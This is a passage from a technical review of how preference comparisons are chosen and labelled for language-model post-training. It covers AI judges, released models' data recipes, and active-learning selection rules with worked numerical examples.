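The first term is what the loss would be if those features were known, and the second is the extra loss from having to learn them. In one of Du and colleagues' simulations, $\Phi$ is about 1.02 and $C_P$ about 0.26, so learning the features adds 6% to the loss when there are four times as many past comparisons as new labels, 25% when the numbers are equal, and 100% when there are a quarter as many. In another simulation, NAOD did worse than the matched design when past data were scarce, about as well when $m$ was about equal to $n$, and better when $m$ was twice as large. A builder with few past comparisons may therefore do better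 with a simpler design.

### What human labels are still for

The Chatbot Arena test used 8,575 past comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn the features, and another 128 comparisons for the initial estimates. Neither set counted towards the budget of 32 to 512 new human labels. At $2 each, the 8,575 human labels would cost about $17,000, far more than the judge labels in the experiment. Many later runs can reuse these labels, but only while the judge, the kinds of prompts and people's preferences stay similar.

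Simply mixing human and AI labels may add little. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not significant. Their reward model treated both kinds of label as equivalent, whereas Du and colleagues' model uses the human labels to correct the judge.

Builders can also have people label the pairs that the judge is most likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with AI labels and then has people annotate selected examples. This uses human time efficiently, but builders who check only suspicious pairs can't tell how often the judge is wrong on the rest.

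Checking a judge therefore requires random samples, including one from the pairs that the selection rule chose. With 400 human labels, a measured agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point drop from the rate on ordinary pairs. That check would cost about $800 at the rate used above. A builder should repeat it after changing the judge or the selection rule, and as the policy's responses change.

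People also have to decide what the judge should reward. Guo and colleagues could make responses shorter by changing one instruction to the judge, but only human ratings could show how much quality users would lose. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts' judgments as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, because a policy can amplify biases in AI labels.

Finally, people need to compare the finished policies, because a policy trained on an AI judge's labels may score well with that judge for qualities that people don't value. To reduce this risk, Guo and colleagues used a different model for their automatic tests. But two AI judges can both prefer longer answers, so the researchers also asked human raters.

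## What the makers of released models report doing

In most technical reports with enough detail to compare, the makers of released models sample responses from a recent version of their own model. Several then pair the best response with the worst. None of these makers chooses pairs by estimating how uncertain the system is about people's preferences.

### From weekly human labels to AI judges

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a pipeline that kept collecting comparisons as the model improved. Crowdworkers talked to the model and, at each turn, picked the better of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. About once a week, the team retrained the reward model and the policy on the new labels and gave the workers the updated policy.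 To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, the team trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included replies from later models.

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches, over a million in total. Annotators wrote a prompt and compared responses from two variants of the model, which made the responses more diverse. They also graded how much better the chosen response was. Meta trained the reward model to put a wider score gap between responses when the grade was higher, which helped most on pairs with clear differences.

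*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta discarded pairs whose responses were graded as similar in quality. Over six rounds, annotators compared responses from two different models and could edit the better one into a third. Meta used only the latest batches for DPO. It also made the prompts more complex as the model improved, concentrating on areas where the model lagged. This is close to choosing prompts by how much their answers would teach the model, although Meta relied on observed weaknesses rather than a measure of uncertainty.

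The Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o instead of human annotators for Tülu 3 (2024). The pipeline followed the UltraFeedback recipe and drew responses from a pool of models that included Tülu 3's own starting model. In the developers' tests, adding unique prompts helped, but adding more pairs from the same prompts did not.

Some builders now reuse the prompts from older preference datasets but ignore the human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons, and uses an open reward model to score new responses from the policy. The team left out prompts with complex constraints because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether a response met them.

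### LLM-jp-4 from prompt to pair

LLM-jp-4 is a family of two Japanese models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe its preference data in unusual detail in *LLM-jp-4*. They drew most prompts at random from the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They also added a set of safety requests. Each fine-tuned model then generated four responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, so the two models trained on different pairs.

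The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The team ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models because their terms might restrict what others could do with the results. The judge wrote a short justification and then scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The pipeline paired the best response with the worst, but kept the pair only if the best scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points.

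If several responses tied for the top score, the pipeline randomly picked one as chosen. If several tied for the bottom score, it picked up to two as rejected, each forming its own pair. Some invented scores illustrate the result:

| Scores of the four responses | Pairs before the length check |
|---|---|
| 10, 8, 7, 3 | One, the 10 against the 3 |
| 9, 9, 6, 6 | Two, one of the 9s against each of the 6s |
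| 8, 7, 7, 7 | None, because the gap is only 1 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | None, because the best response isn't above 6 |

Finally, the pipeline dropped pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. If the chosen response in the second row has 300 tokens and the rejected ones have 250 and 480, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.6, so only the first pair remains. This limits length bias but doesn't remove it, since the chosen response could still be 1.4 times as long in every pair.

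For the safety requests, the judge used a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 mean a safety violation, 3 means safe but unhelpful or badly flawed in some other way, and 4 and 5 mean safe. A pair qualified if the best score was above 3 and the gap between the two scores was at least 1, so a pair scored 5 and 4 qualified even though both responses were safe. Safety requests supplied less than 1% of the final pairs for either model.

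The filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. The models can reason at low, medium or high effort, and high effort often yielded fewer pairs. One mathematics dataset yielded 2,251 pairs for the smaller model at low effort but 478 at high effort. Longer reasoning may have made the answers more uniformly good, or more responses may have been removed for exceeding the 64,000-token limit.

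Liu and colleagues trained on these pairs for two passes with β at 0.5, a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model than the more common 0.1. The final models clearly outperform the previous LLM-jp generation, but so much else changed that the improvement can't be credited to the preference data. The team published no scores from before DPO.

### Variations on the same recipe

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes nearly the same procedure. The fine-tuned model wrote four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged them because the team couldn't afford human labels. The score also depended on length and on the language of the model's reasoning. The team sampled some responses with an added instruction to be verbose, and the judge's scores for these were the opposite of what the team expected. The team concluded that pairs should depend on measured scores rather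 than on how the pipeline produced each response.

*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pool that mixes the model's own responses with existing reference answers. A jury of language models scores them, and ties go to the model's own responses to keep the data close to what the model would write.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a way to make tied scores rare. The judge gives a probability for each score from 1 to 5, and the pipeline averages the scores weighted by those probabilities, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives 4.4. The team scored 6.2 million responses on four aspects of quality, which took about 25 million requests to the judge. The aspects had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with one another, so scoring more than one added little. *Apertus* (2025) compared DPO with a method that learns from a response's rank among reference responses and needs no pairs. The two did about equally well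 with 8 billion parameters, but the rank-based method did better with 70 billion.

Who wrote the chosen response can affect training even when the content is right. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen responses for teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests. When people wrote the refusals, the model refused too often and lost other skills, apparently because the wording was so unlike its own. Training on refusals that the model wrote itself, when prompted with a special instruction, avoided both problems.

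NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) addresses a weakness of strong–weak pairs. To train a reward model, the team included pairs in which the weaker model wrote the good response and the stronger model wrote the bad one. Without these pairs, the good and bad responses would have been too easy to tell apart, and the reward model could have used the stronger model's writing habits to identify the good one. Simply asking strong models for subtly wrong answers didn't work.

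### What the Olmo 3 team tested

The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) contains some of the most useful published tests of preference data. For the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, the team first updated the Tülu 3 pipeline with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and newer response models. These are the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter development model on nine benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average score |
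|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated judge pipeline | 55.4 |
| Updated pipeline, with weak models in every pool | 56.3 |
| Updated pipeline, with weak models and the lowest-scoring response as rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Qwen pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Data from the updated pipeline did no better than the old data. The team suspected that all the responses had become so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Adding weak models and using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one gained 2 points, 1.1 of which came from the change in the rejected response.

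That is probably more than scoring noise would explain. The team measured how much each benchmark score varies across repeated evaluations of the same model, and those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for the average. Differences between training runs would add to this variation.

Combining the two kinds of pairs gained 2.8 points over the Qwen pairs alone. About 70% of that gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Excluding that benchmark reduces the advantage to 1 point.

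For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, the team used only Qwen pairs because too few open reasoning models existed to form a varied pool. In line with the delta learning hypothesis, DPO on these pairs raised a development model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas training the same model to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its score to 64.5.

Curci and colleagues got a much weaker result from the same two Qwen models. Their pairs raised the average scores of two other starting models by 0.2 and 0.3 points, while judge-ranked data from OLMo 2 raised them by 3.2 and 3.8. The Olmo 3 team trained a larger model on different prompts, and either difference could explain the reversal.

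The Olmo 3 team also found that adding more data eventually hurt performance. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the team tuned the number of pairs like any other training setting. The team also had to test the mix of topics, since adding coding prompts lowered coding scores. It tried nine hand-made mixtures and chose the final one based on its results.

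In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team therefore dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This rule is stricter than LLM-jp-4's for long answers and looser for short ones. It would drop a pair with responses of 1,000 and 1,150 tokens but keep one with responses of 60 and 120.

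The length limit lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model ended up better after the reinforcement learning that followed. The team thinks a model with shorter answers makes better use of the fixed response length in that stage.

### Labelling during training

Mistral AI uses the online form of DPO for its small models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the current policy writes two responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. If response A has a 70% chance of being better, the loss treats A as the chosen response with weight 0.7 and B with weight 0.3. At the start of training, this pushes the policy towards A only 40% as strongly as a certain label would, and a pair at 50% has no effect on average. The weighting therefore reduces the influence of close pairs, which a margin filter would remove,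 without needing a threshold.

A response that repeats itself endlessly automatically loses. The team reports that online training matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO and was particularly useful against endless repetition.

NVIDIA's recent models use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), this reward model was trained on public human comparisons and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair of responses to a prompt, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead describes comparing each response with a fixed one from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B-it, which reduces the number to 16. The fixed response could become less useful if the policy learned to beat it almost every time.

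### The recipes side by side

| Model | Prompts | Responses to each prompt | Labeller | Pairing and filters | Refresh | Depends on the current model | Depends on an uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Crowdworkers' conversations | Two from deployed models | Crowdworkers | The two replies shown | About weekly | Responses | Nothing |
| Llama 2 | Annotators' own | Two from different variants | Annotators, with grades | The two responses shown | About weekly | Responses | Nothing |
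| Llama 3 | Annotators' own | Two from different models, plus edits | Annotators, with grades | Drops near-ties | Six rounds | Responses and prompt difficulty | Nothing |
| Tülu 3 | Fine-tuning data and other sets | Four from a pool that includes its own model | GPT-4o | Best against a random lower-rated one | Built once | Some responses | Nothing |
| *LFM2 Technical Report* | Open and proprietary data | Its own, plus reference answers | Jury of language models | Best against worst | Built once | Some responses and tie-breaking | Nothing |
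| *Olmo 3*, Instruct | Fine-tuning data and other sets | Two from Qwen models, or a judged pool | Model size, or GPT-4.1 | Strong against weak, or best against worst; length limit in chat | Built once | Nothing in the Qwen pairs | Nothing |
| *Ministral 3* | Curated instruction data | Two from the current policy | Reward model | Both responses; endless repetition loses | Continuous | Responses | Nothing |
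| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Fine-tuning data | Four from its own model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Best against worst | Built once | Responses | Nothing |
| LLM-jp-4 | Fine-tuning data and safety requests | Four from its own model | gpt-oss-120b | Best against worst; score and length limits | Built once | Responses | Nothing |

When a team builds the dataset once, "current" means the model at the start of DPO, and the pairs stay the same while the policy changes. Ministral 3's win probabilities affect how much a pair counts, not which pair the pipeline samples, so they aren't an exception in the last column.

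Some builders adapt more in the reinforcement learning that follows DPO. Before this stage, the Olmo 3 team had its 7-billion-parameter Think model attempt each problem eight times and removed those it solved more than five times. During training, the pipeline also replaced problems on which every attempt earned the same reward. Both rules depend on the current model, but neither estimates uncertainty about people's preferences.

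### What undisclosed pipelines hide

Liu and colleagues point out that the makers of many leading models don't publish their full development process. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those companies choose comparisons by expected information, or tried it and gave it up. Outsiders also can't attribute a leading model's quality to any particular pairing rule.

Published recipes are a poor guide to unpublished ones. A company that pays experts for every comparison has more to gain from query selection than developers who rely on AI judges, and it has a commercial reason to keep a successful method private.

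The absence of query selection from the published recipes doesn't show that it failed. In their own tests, the makers mostly compared sources of responses, sizes of the quality gap and limits on length. Those tests don't show how an uncertainty-driven rule would have done on the same prompts and budget.

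## Picking comparisons by expected information in language-model training

Several research groups have run the kind of test missing from the makers' reports. The largest gain comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who in March 2026 used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match offline training on 200,000. Choosing informative pairs explains part of that gain, but the pipeline also differed from the offline one in several other ways.

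### An ensemble inside one reward model

Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement requires several reward models, and training a hundred models with 9 billion parameters each would take an enormous amount of compute. Asghari and colleagues instead train one large shared network and put small networks, called heads, on top of it. The shared network turns a prompt and a response into a vector, and each head turns that vector into a score. One head supplies the scores that train the policy. The other hundred only measure uncertainty, and they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

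This design is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input besides the prompt and response. Here that input is a number from 0 to 100 that selects a head. If changing the number changes the score a lot, the labels collected so far aren't enough to determine the score.

Heads that learn from the same labels and features can easily end up alike, as Gleave and Irving suspected of their ensembles. To prevent this, each head adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random network. As labels arrive, the trainable network learns to compensate for the random one on familiar kinds of response, but the random networks still make the heads' scores differ on unfamiliar kinds.

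Melikidze and colleagues use a similar set of heads but keep the shared network frozen. They take the heads' average as the score, then add and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation to get an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate. Because the network is frozen, updates take little compute, but the heads can only use features that the model already has. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that most studies use a single method to estimate uncertainty and judge it by downstream results. This leaves little direct evidence of how closely the spread of the heads matches a reward model's real errors.

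### Which pair goes to the labeller

From the 16 responses to each prompt, the pipeline sends the labeller the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. Asghari and colleagues call this information-directed exploration.

One of their examples asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. With the untrained heads, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" against "Neutral." Here are invented predictions from three heads for the same two pairs:

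| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." | 52% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 0.0003 |
| "positive" against "Neutral." | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0.06 |

For the second pair, the predictions differ from their mean by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06, which is 225 times that of the first pair. Selecting the pair closest to a predicted tie would mean choosing the first, where the answer could only reveal a preference about wording.

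The ranking changes as labels come in. If labels on similar prompts moved the three predictions for the second pair to 88%, 85% and 82%, their variance would fall to 0.0006, and the pipeline would probably choose a different pair to label.

### The four versions

Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of the pipeline, all starting from the same fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

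| Version | Source of the responses to label | Pair sent to the labeller | Pairs that train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Random |
| Periodic | Policy refreshed every 25,600 labels | Random | Random |
| Online | Policy updated every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 responses | The labelled pair, plus high-scoring against low-scoring responses |
| Information-directed | Policy updated every 64 labels | Highest-variance pair from 16 responses | As in the online version |

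The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew the winner at random with that probability. The labels were therefore noisy, as human labels are, but the noise had exactly the form assumed by the reward model being trained.

The team measured each policy's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 unseen prompts, using the same simulator. A policy that learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would therefore score higher in the evaluation too.

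### How much of the gain comes from choosing pairs

The tenfold saving is for the information-directed version relative to the offline one, so it combines the benefits of going online and choosing pairs. The online version with random pairs is a much better control for isolating the effect of choosing pairs. It differs from the information-directed version in how it picks pairs and in having a simpler main head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a more complex head didn't help the other versions.

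The paper plots the win rates of all four versions but doesn't report how many labels the online version needed to match offline training. According to a review in The Weekly Salt's newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the plain online and periodic versions improve on offline training but don't match the version that chooses its pairs. Choosing pairs therefore added to the gain from going online, but it accounts for only part of the tenfold saving in labels.

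The periodic version provides little evidence about the headline comparison because, at 20,000 labels, it hasn't switched to a new policy and is still collecting comparisons of the starting model's responses, just like the offline version.

The online version's own advantage comes from more than fresh responses. It trains the policy on pairs with extreme scores, while the offline version uses random pairs. It also includes a correction that the team calls an affirmative nudge. The policy update multiplies the gradient of a response's log probability by

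$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that the response beats the other one, and $\epsilon$ is the nudge, a small positive number. If $p$ is 90% for the better response, the two multipliers without the nudge are 0.4 and −0.4. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to 0.45 and −0.35, so the policy raises good responses slightly more than it lowers bad ones. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a number of batches, and lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint gave worse results than the nudge did. Updating the policy online without any reward model was only somewhat better than offline training.

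### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so this extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the amount of data in the experiment. They fitted each curve with the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

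where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each version. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly the win rate approaches 100%.

Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ information-directed labels grows as $n$ raised to the ratio of the two exponents. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.5 beyond 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be about 70-fold. The projection therefore depends heavily on a small difference in how two curves bend. The Weekly Salt also doubts that it would hold for real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

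### Why the policy trains on different pairs

Since the labels train only the reward model, the pipeline can choose pairs by one rule to learn what people prefer and by another to improve the policy. For each labelled prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on a pair made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The pipeline then samples 16 responses to each of 64 additional, unlabelled prompts and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. Three quarters of the policy's training pairs therefore come from the extremes of the reward model's ranking.

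The best pair for training the reward model is often a poor one for training the policy. If the main head gave "positive" a 60% chance of beating "Neutral.", the multiplier before the nudge would be 0.1, and the prediction might well be wrong. With a score gap of 3, the higher-scoring response has a 95% predicted chance of winning, and the multiplier is 0.45. Labeling that pair would teach the reward model little, but training the policy on it passes on what the reward model has already learned.

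Ordinary DPO has no separate reward model, so each labelled pair must both provide information about preferences and train the language model directly. Selecting uncertain pairs may therefore produce informative labels on pairs that are bad training examples.

### Choosing which prompts need a label

Asghari and colleagues request one label for every prompt, even when the heads agree about all 16 responses. They suggest that future work could choose which prompts to send for labelling. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) does this, sending only some prompts to the labeller and letting the reward model label the rest.

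Their policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of a reward-model ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. The pipeline then calculates the entropy of the votes,

$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$. If five members all vote for the same response, the entropy is 0. If they split 2, 2 and 1 between three responses, it is 1.05. For each batch, the pipeline picks the threshold that best separates the scores into a high and a low group, and requests real labels only for the high group.

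The pipeline chooses response pairs differently depending on whether the label is real or comes from the ensemble. For a real label, it draws one ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest. It pairs this with the response whose score gap to the first varies most across the ensemble. When the ensemble supplies the label, the pipeline uses the pair whose winner the ensemble predicts most confidently. These self-labelled pairs train only the policy, because training the reward model on its own predictions would make it more confident without giving it new information.

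Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and takes the response it scores highest. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), a forerunner of the DeepMind study, trained only the reward model and got its best results by choosing both responses this way. The method favours responses that might be the best in the pool, whereas the variance rule can use a label to find out which of two bad responses is worse.

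Singhal and colleagues also try to avoid pairs with no clear winner. They drop a pair if the members' individual predictions are, on average, too close to 50% (roughly between 29% and 71%), so a pair on which confident members disagree is kept. The filter can remove useful pairs, since members may predict 50% because they haven't yet learned anything about the responses.

AERO achieved higher win rates than online DPO and two exploration methods for the same number of labels, with a reward model in place of human labellers. The tests used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three runs each. The lead was smallest over SEA, which also uses Thompson sampling but doesn't route prompts by uncertainty. The lead over online DPO is harder to interpret, because AERO's policy also trains on many pairs that don't count towards its label total.

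### Weighting errors by their effect on the policy

Choosing pairs by disagreement or D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the reward, whether or not that uncertainty affects what the policy will do. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (June 2026) instead derives a criterion from the quality of the final policy. It assumes that the builder generates a large pool of responses for each prompt, chooses all the pairs before collecting any labels, and then trains with DPO.

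Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the features of a response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the simplest case, where the policy's log probabilities are linear in the features, the criterion is to minimise

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[g g^\top\big], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\,\phi(x,y)\big]$$

The vector $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. $\Sigma$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the pairs the builder plans to label, and it serves as the information matrix from classical experimental design. Its inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ is large in directions that few comparisons test, and the parameter estimates will have large errors in those directions.

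The matrix $I$ describes the policy rather than the comparisons. It is large in directions along which the policy's responses vary, because an error there shifts a lot of probability from some responses to others. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the parameter errors weighted by how much probability they shift.

Near the best policy, the loss from a parameter error grows with the square of the error, weighted by $I$. With $n$ labels, the covariance of the errors is roughly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}/n$, so the expected loss is roughly proportional to $\operatorname{tr}(I\Sigma^{-1})/n$. The paper proves bounds of this form: an upper bound for DPO and a lower bound for any method that estimates the policy from the same comparisons. The bounds differ by constant factors and assume, among other things, that the model can represent the best policy exactly.

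For example, suppose responses differ in accuracy and in whether they are in verse. Accuracy has a variance of 1 among the policy's responses. Only about 4% of them are in verse, which gives that feature a variance of about 0.04. Each comparison tests one feature, with a difference of one unit. If a share $s$ of the comparisons tests accuracy, the criterion is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{s} + \frac{0.04}{1-s}$$

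For a fixed number of labels, expected loss is lowest, at a relative value of 1.44, when five sixths of the comparisons test accuracy. D-optimal design would split the comparisons equally between accuracy and verse, for a value of 2.08, and would need 44% more labels to reach the same expected loss. The equal split collects more information about people's taste in verse than is useful for a policy that rarely writes it.

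### The plug-in design

The ideal weights depend on the best policy, which nobody knows before collecting labels, so the paper calculates both matrices from the starting model. This is reasonable because DPO penalizes drifting away from the starting model. The paper proves that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the ideal one, and that factor depends on how far the best policy is from the starting model.

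In the verse example, if people turned out to love verse and the best policy used it half the time, the variance would be 0.25 instead of 0.04. The ideal design would then spend a third of its comparisons on verse instead of a sixth, and the plug-in design's expected loss would be 20% higher than the ideal design's. The error can be larger when the starting model almost never produces something that people would strongly prefer.

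*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) applies a similar principle to reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. It recommends reducing uncertainty about the reward in directions that good policies are likely to use. Because the best policy is unknown, the method also has to use a computable substitute for it.

The criterion also leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one response beats the other. In classical design, this factor lowers the value of a pair with a predictable winner. Before DPO training begins, the model's implied $p$ is 50% for every pair, so including the factor would not change a design based on the starting model. But people may agree almost unanimously about some of those pairs, and the criterion will overestimate how much information their labels provide.

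In practice, the features are the language model's internal representation of the last token of each response. An optimisation algorithm assigns a weight to every candidate pair, and the pipeline draws pairs with probabilities based on those weights. The pipeline chooses all the pairs in advance, so it suits builders who send human labellers one large batch, but it can't change its choices if the first labels are surprising.

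### Tests of the trace criterion

In simulations with known true rewards, the plug-in design did almost as well as the ideal one, and both beat choosing pairs uniformly. The worst rule sampled responses from the starting model, much as most pipelines do when they sample two responses. But the simulations were set up to disadvantage this rule. The starting model put most of its probability on a few responses, so the rule kept comparing the same ones.

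Two experiments used real language models. In one, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The team tested the criterion in two ways, first by using it to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and then by using it to choose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both tests, the trained models balanced reward against drift from the starting model better than the baseline did. The team repeated the tests 30 and 80 times, respectively, with new data, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

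The baselines were weak, though. They used the first 175 prompts, or the first two responses to each prompt, which amounts to random selection if the order is arbitrary. None of the language-model tests compared the criterion with D-optimal design or ensemble disagreement, so these results don't show that weighting by the policy adds anything to ordinary query selection.

The other experiment used 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The team used the criterion to select 50% or 60% of the comparisons, trained the model on them, and asked GPT-4.1 whether the model's responses were better than the chosen responses in the dataset. The criterion beat the baseline at all three sampling temperatures, but the baseline was the first 50% or 60% of the dataset, which is not a random sample if the file groups similar comparisons together. Each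 win rate came from 500 prompts, so its standard error is about two percentage points. The dataset has only one response pair per entry, so the experiment tested choosing among existing comparisons, not choosing responses from a pool.

Du and colleagues' experiment with biased AI judges included D-optimal selection, which had slightly lower regret than their policy-weighted design without the bias adjustment. The result therefore provides no evidence of an advantage from policy weighting alone, though it may not apply to human labels.

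### Asking until the winner is clear

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (February 2026) aims instead to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair. Once the sign of a score gap is clear, its exact size doesn't matter for this goal. The paper therefore considers both the width of each pair's confidence interval, which is the range of score gaps plausible given the labels so far, and whether the interval includes zero. Classical designs consider only the width.

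Its simpler method asks about the pair with the highest value of

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

A negative value means that the interval excludes zero and the winner is clear. Suppose a pipeline has three candidate pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Half-width minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right and a wrong translation into a rare language | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
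| A blunt and a gentle review of a poem | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two nearly identical summaries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule that reduces the widest interval would choose the translations, even though it is already clear which one is better. A rule that favors the closest tie would choose the summaries, which differ too little for the model to learn much from them. The combined rule chooses the reviews.

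The paper proves how many labels this can save when there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. A classical rule keeps labelling all the pairs about equally often until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The combined rule stops labelling each easy pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the combined rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000.

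A second, more complex algorithm has a guarantee for any set of pairs without exact ties. The main term in the number of labels it needs is close to the minimum for any method, as long as the true gaps aren't too large. The proof relies on a confidence formula that is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence which pairs were labeled. The algorithm therefore collects all the labels again at the end, which a builder paying for labels would be unlikely to do.

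Identifying the better response in every pair also takes many labels. With a reward gap of 0.1, people choose the better response 52.5% of the time. Settling such a pair takes about 80 times as many labels as settling one with a gap of 1, yet choosing the wrong response loses only a tenth as much reward. A policy-weighted criterion would give these pairs much less weight, though a builder who needs a reward model for fine distinctions might accept the extra labeling.

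In the paper's main experiment, the simpler method chose batches of 50 existing comparisons from Anthropic's dataset to train a scoring layer on a frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The resulting layer predicted unseen labels more accurately than layers trained using five other selection rules, including random selection, D-optimal design and choosing the comparisons closest to a tie. D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly, while choosing the comparisons closest to a tie started slowly and nearly caught up.

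The team also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight new responses to each prompt. On average, two larger reward models scored the new method's choices higher than those of all five alternatives, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. The paper does not establish how much these gains would improve a trained policy.

### Exploration bonuses

All of these rules can choose only from responses that the policy has already written. Exploration bonuses address this by changing the policy's training objective so that it writes more responses whose value is uncertain. For DPO, the general form is

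$$\max_\pi \; L(\pi) + \alpha\, G(\pi)$$

where $L$ measures how well the policy fits the labels so far, $G$ is the bonus and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A common choice is based on optimism. Among the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the method prefers one under which some policy would earn a very high reward. Responses that could plausibly be excellent then become more likely until labels show otherwise.

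*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that VPO, an optimistic method, can still make the wrong comparisons. Suppose there are three possible responses, and A is better than B and C, which are equally good. If A hasn't appeared yet, the gap between A and each of the others is uncertain. VPO may then make B and C more likely and compare the two, which reveals nothing about A. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy will remain poor for the first 11,000 rounds.

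One remedy is to compare each new response with one from the starting model, but if that model is poor, the new response nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, so the comparison response improves during training. They prove that this avoids the exponential delays, but only for a fixed list of responses to a single prompt, and they don't test it on a language model.

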